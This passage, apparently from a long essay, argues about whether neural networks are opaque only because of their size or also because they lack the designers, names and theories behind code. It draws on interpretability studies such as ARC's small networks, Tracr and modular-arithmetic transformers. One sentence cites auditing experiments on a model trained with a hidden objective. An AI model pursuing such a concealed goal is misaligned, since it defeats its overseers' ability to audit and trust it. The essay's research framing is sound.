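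This reply doesn't fit well with the rest of his argument. If size is enough to make a model opaque, a large random forest should be opaque, whatever people usually think. He adds that small online random forests are transparent, but because they are small, they don't combine all three properties. The example shows that instrumentality and incrementality together don't make a small model opaque, but not whether they contribute to opacity in a large one.

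His other reply is that he knows of no small model that is inference-opaque. He proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none.

### Small networks that researchers can't explain

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a good test of the hypothesis that size alone makes networks opaque. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The center's researchers spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

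| Length of list | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Do the researchers understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the possible inputs into six regions and checked the network's formula in each. From this they calculated that it should make about one mistake in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list these networks process, so the method would not work for the largest of the three.

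They could describe what five of the 16 neurons do. For example, one roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another records how much the latest number raises that maximum. Most of the remaining 11, however, have many more strong connections.

ARC's standard for understanding a network is higher than Søgaard's. Its researchers count a network as fully understood only if they can work out its accuracy from its structure, with an explanation that isn't too long and doesn't depend on coincidences. By a looser standard, they already understand part of the 432-parameter network. But they can't yet say in general why it gives the answers it does, which is how Søgaard defines inference-opacity.

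He could reply that 432 parameters is not small. He gives no limit, however, and if "small" just means small enough to understand, his hypothesis can't be false. A programmer can do the same task in one line, provided that no two numbers are equal:

```
position = numbers.index(sorted(numbers)[-2])
```

The line sorts a copy of the list, takes the second-to-last number, and finds its position in the original. But one line is much smaller than 432 numbers, so size could still explain the contrast.

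A second network, which ARC's researchers designed by hand for lists of ten, offers a better comparison. For each position, it computes the largest number in the rest of the list, and it uses the results to find the second-largest number with 99 per cent accuracy. It has 22 neurons, so by the same count it has 726 parameters, though some may be zero. The researchers can explain this network because they chose its weights to follow a plan, but they can't explain the smaller, trained one. At least for networks of this size, then, difficulty of explanation doesn't depend only on the number of parameters.

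Research on other small networks gives Søgaard's argument more support. According to IAIFI, an American institute for research on AI and physics, researchers have worked out how some networks do clock arithmetic, in which three hours after 10 is 1. Some of these networks use a familiar method, others use a stranger one that the researchers named Pizza, and some use even more complicated methods. So even with such a simple task, understanding one network doesn't guarantee understanding another.

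*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a transformer trained as a puzzle. The solvers worked out how it labels its inputs, but not the rule behind the labels in its training data. They argue that nobody could feasibly recover that rule from the network, because the network never learned it. So experts can understand how a network works and still be unable to tell from it what rule it was meant to learn.

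### Enough to cause opacity, but not the only cause

Even if every huge model is opaque, size need not be the only cause. The same is true of the difficult book in Søgaard's example, whose subject and sentences each make it hard to read. He accepts that he has not proved that size is the only property that is enough by itself to make a network opaque. He tested five properties, and a proof would have to cover every other possible one.

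Søgaard might have added how the parts connect as a separate factor. He notes that dependencies between parameters make dense networks more complex than Naive Bayes, but he doesn't test these dependencies separately. In ARC's 432-parameter network, researchers could describe only the neurons with few strong connections.

A large number of parameters does not always make a model opaque. A table of every product from 1 × 1 to 1,000 × 1,000 has a million entries, but the rule that each entry is its row number times its column number explains them all, though someone would still have to check the table for misprints. A model is opaque because of its size only if it has no short explanation, or nobody can find one.

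Søgaard attributes the opacity of networks to size, though he acknowledges in a footnote that one type of network may need a million parameters to do what another does with a thousand. But if size means the length of the shortest good explanation, it is hardly surprising that large models are hard to understand, and we would still need to know why some networks with few parameters need long explanations.

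### One answer from a tree with a million branches

Søgaard's huge decision tree also shows that the difficulty of inspection depends on what a reader wants to know. An evenly balanced tree with about a million yes-or-no questions has 20 levels, so any one input passes through only 20 questions. At three seconds per question, a person could follow one decision in a minute, but reading every question once would take about five months of full-time work.

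Someone whose loan application the tree rejected might be satisfied with the 20 questions and answers. A regulator who wants to know what kinds of people the tree rejects would need to compare up to a million paths. Søgaard's definition concerns why the model gives its outputs "in general", so he can fairly call the tree opaque despite the short paths.

The shape of the tree also matters. If the million questions form a single chain, one input might have to go through all of them. In a network with a million weights, a single input can involve nearly all of the weights. These three models are about the same size, but following one answer takes 20 steps in the balanced tree and up to a million in the other two.

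### Grasping a model at once or step by step

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, calls a model *fathomable* if a person can take in the whole of it at once, and *intelligible* if they can at least inspect it step by step. Every model is *tractable*, meaning that its mathematics is exact and open to view.

| Example | Tractable | Intelligible | Fathomable |
|---|---|---|---|
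| Simple linear regression, which fits a line to data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long lists of rules, random forests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Image networks, human beings | Yes | No | No |

Zerilli says that large linear models are hard to understand only because of practical limits such as human working memory. He thinks the opacity of neural networks is "categorically different" and in a sense a matter of principle, because it is practically impossible to separate the effects of so many interacting inputs. That reason doesn't seem to support such a strong conclusion, because if the obstacle is practical, a reader with more time or a better memory might overcome it.

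Søgaard objects that Zerilli relies too much on linearity. A rule that returns "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is nonlinear but easy to understand. This is true, but Zerilli says only that linear models are intelligible, not that all intelligible models are linear. Zerilli's list of intelligible models includes random forests and long lists of rules, which usually aren't linear.

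Søgaard's other objection is that one can generally translate a neural network into a decision tree, for which he cites a 2022 paper by Aytekin. If networks are unintelligible, he argues, trees should be too. For inputs between 0 and 1, the exclusive-or network from earlier becomes:

```
total = x1 + x2
if total <= 1: return total
return 2 - total
```

As in verification, each pattern of active ReLU units is a separate case, and the tree's tests determine which case applies. One test is enough here, because h₂ is active only when the total is above 1 and the other two units don't need their own tests.

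Translating a network with 300 units into a decision tree could require as many as 2³⁰⁰ branches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, although many combinations may never occur. Each question in the tree can also involve a weighted sum of all the inputs, whereas an ordinary tree might ask only whether an applicant has a job. The translation shows that a tree could do everything the network does, but not that the network is as easy to read as a tree of the same size. An inspector couldn't use the translation if the tree were too large to write down.

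### How opacity can vary by degree

Under Søgaard's test, a model is either opaque or not, but ARC's networks suggest that opacity increases gradually with size. Researchers understand the network with 10 parameters, more or less understand the one with 32, and understand parts of the one with 432. This fits San Pedro's view that opacity comes in degrees and his argument that people can reduce it by using what they know.

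His example is a computer simulation of a pendulum. If θ is the angle of the swing, L the pendulum's length and g the strength of gravity, its motion follows this equation:

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

For swings of any size, a computer has to approximate the solution numerically. But for small angles, sin θ is nearly equal to θ. At 10 degrees the difference is only about half a per cent. Replacing sin θ with θ gives an equation that a student can solve exactly:

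θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

Here θ₀ is the starting angle. San Pedro counts this version as fully transparent, since a person can follow every step. He also considers the objection that the opacity has only moved into the expert's knowledge. Someone who uses the formula without knowing why the replacement works, or when it stops working, gains little understanding. People can't always simplify a problem this far, and a person's abilities may set a minimum level of opacity for some processes.

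The pendulum example is also awkward for Søgaard. The original equation is short, and removing its nonlinearity makes the simulation unnecessary. He could say that the simulation is opaque because it takes so many steps, which is a kind of size, but it takes that many steps because the equation is nonlinear.

If opacity comes in degrees, researchers can ask how much each property adds to the difficulty at a given size, instead of looking for one property that causes all of it. They can also narrow the question, since a network may be much easier to explain for one kind of input than for all of them, just as the pendulum is easier to explain for small swings.

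### What this implies for conventional programs

Søgaard writes about machine learning, but his argument also applies to code. If size is enough to make a decision tree opaque, it should make the Linux kernel opaque too, even though every line is in a language that programmers can read. No expert could say in general why its 31.4 million lines of code behave as they do. A maintainer who knows one driver well can still explain that driver, so the kernel is more opaque for some questions than others.

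Programs also provide some of the best evidence that size isn't the only cause of opacity. Contracts make a program slightly longer but far easier to check. Toyota's use of global variables made its throttle software unusually hard to read.

Søgaard's argument about the chance copy applies to code too. If random typing produced an exact copy of the kernel, the copy would run the same way, and its instructions would be no harder to follow. But a reader would have no reason to trust its comments or function names, because nobody would have chosen them to describe what the code does.

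## The arguments that networks lack something code has

Programmers write comments to explain what their code is for. Nobody chose a network's weights, so nobody could have explained them in the same way. Some philosophers and computer scientists think differences like this make networks opaque in a way that size can't account for, but they disagree about what is missing.

### The understanding that programmers carry in their heads

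Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text is secondary. He calls this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say how each part corresponds to something in the world and why they wrote it that way. When the world changes, they can see which change to the program would fit its design.

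In one of Naur's cases, group A had written a compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A, but in several important cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the design because they ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Members of group A spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, its original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

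Naur also describes a system of about 200,000 lines that monitors industrial production. Programmers who had worked on it for years found faults using little more than the annotated code and what they already knew, and they couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran individual installations had full documentation and guidance, but they regularly had problems that the experienced team could easily solve.

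In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still produce useful results, but nobody can change it intelligently. He calls it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and would usually prefer that a new team write a new program.

Naur's account of programs suggests that networks might differ from them in kind. Even if nobody can read an old program now, somebody once understood it, whereas nobody has ever understood a trained network in that way. The people who trained it may have a theory of the training, and can say why they chose the data and the measure of error, but they can't say why a particular weight is 0.3.

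This separates code from networks less than it first seems to. If Naur is right, the theory isn't in the files, so someone who has only the files lacks it, whether they contain code or a network's weights. Code does carry traces of the theory, such as names and a division into functions, and these help. But group B had plenty of them and still misread the design.

Naur's cases are also about changing a program, which often takes more understanding than inspecting it. An inspector checking whether a valve can open while a pump is running doesn't need to know where the designers would have put a second valve. And designers can be wrong about their own systems. Toyota, for instance, told NASA that its throttle software used far less memory than Barr later calculated.

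### Programs that nobody understood as a whole

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, warned in a 1976 book that people were relying on computers "whose programs no one any longer knows explicitly or understands". *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* (Lo, 2022) quotes the passage. Programmers avoid making large changes to a system they don't understand, so Weizenbaum expected such systems to be hard to change and to keep growing.

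The words "any longer" suggest that somebody once understood these programs, which would make them dead programs in Naur's sense. An older article, *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), is a better reply to the argument from Naur. It describes Mathlab, a program that does applied mathematics. Users who think one of its results is wrong must either have found a programming error or disagree with a specific mathematical theory. But many of the programs governments and armies relied on had no such theory behind them. Weizenbaum calls them "enormous patchworks of programming techniques strung together to make them work", and mentions systems for choosing targets in Vietnam. If that is accurate, no team ever had a theory of any of these programs as a whole.

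Lo cites a 1967 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that even a program's author might have only a very incomplete idea of when its procedures would call on one another.

Even in a patchwork program, whoever adds a patch usually knows what failure it is meant to stop, and may have written that down. Training changes all the weights together, and makes every change for the same reason, that it slightly reduces the error on some examples. So a patchwork program may have explanations for many of its patches but none for the whole, while a newly trained network has neither. Code written by an AI model may also lack both, if no person ever understood it.

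### Whether only networks hide what they have learned

Boge argued in 2022 that deep networks are opaque in two ways. People may not know how a network learns, and they may not know what it has learned, meaning which features of the data it relies on. He thinks the second kind of opacity has no counterpart in simulations or other scientific models.

Boge's argument starts from what the numbers mean. In an equation for an object bouncing on a spring, one number stands for friction and another for the frequency of the bounce. In a network, people give meanings to the inputs and outputs, but the weights are only adjusted until the outputs are right. A simulation also begins with somebody's idea of the thing it simulates, which the code implements. Boge concludes that everything that explains a simulation's success is in an algorithm people wrote, whereas a network's success depends on features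 nobody specified.

He treats the two kinds of opacity as separate because researchers can study one without the other. Boge and Grünke describe an example of each. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tracked small networks as they learned to give yes-or-no answers about patterns of 12 points on a sphere. The layers first gained information about the right answer, and then, over a much longer period, lost information about the input. This finding about how networks learn doesn't depend on what the points stand for, though later researchers found that it depends heavily on which non-linear function the network uses.

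In a 2018 study, the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek examined what a network had learned. They trained networks to pick out simulated particle collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle. To test whether a network relied on the particle's mass, they gave less weight to collisions with common mass values and more to those with rare ones, until every value counted equally and the mass carried no information. They scored the network on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

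For one version of the particle, removing the mass brought the score down to about 0.5, so the network had relied on nothing else. For another, the score stayed above 0.6 until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the decay products fly off. This is good evidence about what the networks used, but the physicists knew which quantities to try because they had built the simulated particle themselves. Boge worries about a network that detects something new, for which nobody yet has the right concept.

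Søgaard points out that people commonly call other learning methods opaque too, such as kernel support vector machines and stacked ensembles, so whatever is unique to deep networks must be narrower than opacity. Lo gives the example of collaborative filtering, a method for recommending films that finds its own features to describe them. These features needn't match a human label such as "romantic comedy". Both cases suggest that unknown content comes from learning from data in general, not just from deep networks, but they don't show that conventional code has it.

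A conventional program can also contain numbers chosen because they fit the data. The best evidence for this comes from the simulations that Boge and Grünke studied at ATLAS, a large experiment at the CERN particle physics laboratory. About a million lines of code can be relevant to a full simulation. Some parts follow from physical theory. Others are formulas with adjustable numbers that physicists fitted to measurements because they lacked details such as the exact purity of the materials in the detector.

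Simulations can also depart from the ideas they began with. In the 1950s an early simulation of the atmosphere became unstable. Researchers later fixed this by making the model conserve kinetic energy, although real air loses some of it as heat. Boge accepts such examples but thinks people can, at least in principle, trace these changes and reduce their effects.

### What Boge and Grünke concluded earlier

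Boge's later claim is stronger than the conclusion he and Grünke had reached together. They found that complexity makes both simulations and networks opaque, and that networks are also opaque because of how they are trained. One network in their examples had five hidden layers of 300 units each, which gives 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, routes through those layers. They thought training added to this opacity because researchers hand over control to an automatic process, and nobody can work back from the final weights to the steps that produced them.

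They say this opacity is different in kind from that of simulations, but not unique to machine learning. They compare a network to any scientific instrument that its users don't fully understand. The new inner layer that engineers installed in the ATLAS detector in 2014 had been built from plans, but physicists still had to use collisions from 2015 to find out exactly what material it contained, down to the capacitors on its surface.

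For unknown content, the comparison is with Johann Balmer, who in 1885 found a formula for the wavelengths of some of the light that hydrogen gives off:

λ = 364.5 × n² / (n² − 4) nanometres

With n = 3, Balmer's formula gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. The formula worked for decades before quantum theory explained it. Boge and Grünke argue that a network that finds an unexplained pattern leaves scientists in the same position.

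That answers only part of Boge's later argument. Anyone could see Balmer's pattern, and only the reason for it was unknown. When a network finds a pattern, people may not even know what the pattern is. A closer comparison would be a Balmer who could predict every wavelength but couldn't write down the formula.

### Opacity that a better reader wouldn't remove

Humphreys defines opacity by what some agent doesn't know, so a better agent might always remove it. Boge and Grünke add a stricter category, fundamental opacity, which no agent of any kind could overcome. To test for it, they use a demon that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, with a mind like ours but vastly more powerful. The demon could follow every step of a simulation and, if it knew the data and the starting weights, every step of a network's training. By this test, the complexity of a simulation and the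 training of a network are obstacles only to limited agents like us. Boge and Grünke suspect that searching for an explanation of a new pattern in nature may be different, because there may be no systematic way to go through every possible theory.

In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some opacity in computational methods doesn't come from the limits of whoever is inspecting them, and would remain even without those limits. If that is right, faster AI readers would not be enough to remove it.

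Missing information is one way this could happen. The weight in the earlier example starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number the program reads. It ends at 5 whether the program reads 4 and then 8, or 8 and then 6. If nobody kept the data, no amount of computation could recover from the 5 which numbers the program had read.

The same thing happens with code. Two source files that differ only in their comments usually compile to the same instructions, so nobody can recover the comments from the instructions. In the Toyota case, restarting the car erased the evidence of what the software had done. Alvarado makes the claim about simulations as well as machine learning, so even if true, it doesn't distinguish networks from programs. Rice's theorem, which sets the strictest limit on what any reader can determine, applies to programs but not to networks of fixed size.

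### What exactly is opaque

Some of these arguments are about different things. In 2025 the philosophers Raleigh and Knoks asked what is opaque in a neural network. They cite the vision scientist David Marr and research on circuits, such as the work on GPT-2 small.

Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information: what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and how its physical parts carry out those steps. For the nine-number exclusive-or network, a reader can know both what it computes and which steps it uses. For a network trained to find the second-largest number in a list, people know exactly what it should compute but may not know the steps. For a large language model, people know all the arithmetic but only fragments of the steps, and their only complete statement of what the model computes is the weights themselves.

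An old program may be opaque at a different level from a network. A programmer can often follow the steps of an old payroll program without knowing why it treats employees hired before 1987 differently. Naur thought a team takes this sort of knowledge with it when it leaves. Boge's argument is mostly about representations, since a network's users may know which particle it is meant to detect but not which features of the data it uses.

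### The case that software hides more

Lo agrees that networks work in ways people can't translate into their own reasoning, but thinks conventional software gives its makers a greater advantage over everyone else. Programmers may not follow every detail of their software, but they wrote it in readable statements and understand its logic, which outsiders usually don't. The weights of a complex trained model are obscure even to the people who trained it, so they have little advantage over outsiders.

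The makers of a model still know more than outsiders about how they collected the data, chose the type of model and specified its inputs. Lo thinks a fairly small staff of independent auditors could check these things, because training code is short and relies on standard libraries. A large codebase needs many more readers, and publishing it doesn't guarantee that enough people will read it. Lo cites a 2006 study of OpenBSD, whose code is public, which found that flaws from the original code had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Another study of 17 widely used software packages found no significant difference between open and closed ones in the severity of their published flaws.

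Anthropic's experiments with a hidden objective give Lo some support, because AI auditors did much better by searching the right part of the training data than by reading descriptions of activations. EASA's rules for aircraft also strongly emphasize the training data.

But the training data for a large language model are much harder to read than the training code. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 33,000 working years to read a trillion words, compared with 100 for the Linux kernel. An auditor could sample or search the data, but would still struggle to rule out a rare exception. The proposal works much better for small models trained on limited data.

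Lo's argument is also about whether one party knows more than another, not whether either understands the model. If neither a bank nor its regulator can say why a model rejects certain applicants, the bank has no unfair advantage, but the applicants still don't get an explanation. Lo thinks the better response is to restrict such models to uses where there is good evidence that they work. That may be sensible, but it doesn't make the models easier to inspect.

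### Compiled code without its names

If networks are hard to inspect because they lack names, a specification, a designer or separate modules, then systems with only some of these should be easier to inspect than networks but harder than code that has them all.

Software companies often remove function names from compiled code before selling it. Compiled code can also be far longer than its source. Boge and Grünke cite an estimate by the sociologist Nicole Saam that a simulation with tens of thousands of lines of source code could compile to several million lines. Readers can still often work out where functions begin and which ones call which. Decompilers turn the instructions back into something like source code, though they have to invent names for the variables.

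Contag and colleagues read Volkswagen's engine software in this form, with Bosch's function sheets to help, and found the defeat device without reading the whole program. They had no help from the engineers who knew the program's design and could presumably have explained it. Much of what the engineers had built into the program was still there without the names, including its division into units and the settings each unit used.

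### Networks made from known programs

A compiler can also turn a program into a network. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which takes a program in a small language called RASP and calculates the weights of a transformer that does the same thing. This program works out, for each letter in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
previous = select(indices, indices, <=)
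answer = aggregate(previous, is_x)
```

For the text "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the network, a layer of neurons carries out the first line of the program, and an attention head does the rest by averaging over all the positions so far. Tracr records which of the numbers passed between layers represent which variable, so a reader with that record can follow the network about as easily as the program.

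Having a designer makes a network easier to inspect only if the designer explains it or leaves its structure in a form that other people can recognise. Suppose one layer passes two numbers, p and q, to the next layer, which needs only p. The first layer could instead pass r = p + q and s = p − q, and the next could compute (r + s)/2. The result would be the same, but neither r nor s would stand for a single variable. Somebody could mix all the numbers passing between the layers of a Tracr network in this way and adjust the weights to match. The network would have the same designer, source program and behaviour, but it would be much harder to read for anyone who didn't know how the numbers had been mixed.

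### A trained network that people learned to read

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37. It had more than 200,000 weights, and nobody had told it what method to use. The researchers noticed that it represented numbers as waves, using sines and cosines. Leaving aside how strongly it weighted each wave, its score for a possible answer c to the sum a + b was roughly:

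score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The values of k were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. For an answer off by one, the five cosines add up to about −2. A single wave would separate the two much less. With k = 1 alone, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998.

The researchers tested this account by removing waves from the network's computation. Removing the ones they had identified ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did no harm. They had explained most of the method, but not every detail of how the neurons multiplied waves together. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues filled in a similar gap for a related network, whose neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles.

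Nobody had a theory of this network, in Naur's sense, until the researchers built one. They could say what its parts did and predict the effects of removing some of them. So a network may be understandable even if nobody has understood it yet.

The table compares these cases with Naur's compiler and with the 432-parameter network from ARC's collection, which finds the second-largest number in a list.

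| System | Named parts | Specification | Living designer | Separable modules | How readable it proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naur's compiler, with group A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Easy for group A, hard for group B |
| Volkswagen's compiled code | No | Partly, in Bosch's sheets | Yes, but not helping | Mostly | Readers found what they were looking for |
| Tracr network | Yes, in a separate record | Yes | Yes | Yes | About as readable as the program |
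| Clock-arithmetic network | No | Yes | None | Partly, as separate waves | Mostly explained, after a lot of research |
| ARC's 432-parameter network | No | Yes | None | Few that anyone has found | Five of 16 neurons described |

The networks in the last two rows both came from training, with no designer and no names for their parts, and both had a task that anyone can state in a sentence. The clock-arithmetic network has about 500 times as many weights as ARC's, yet people understand it better. ARC's stricter standard for understanding explains some of the difference. But the clock-arithmetic network used a method that mathematicians already knew how to describe, with a few waves that researchers could study one at a time. Nobody has found anything as convenient in most of ARC's network.

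A designed system is more likely to have a short explanation, because people have to understand their own plans to carry them out. Training can also produce a system with a short explanation, but we can't know in advance whether it will, and there is no designer to ask afterward.
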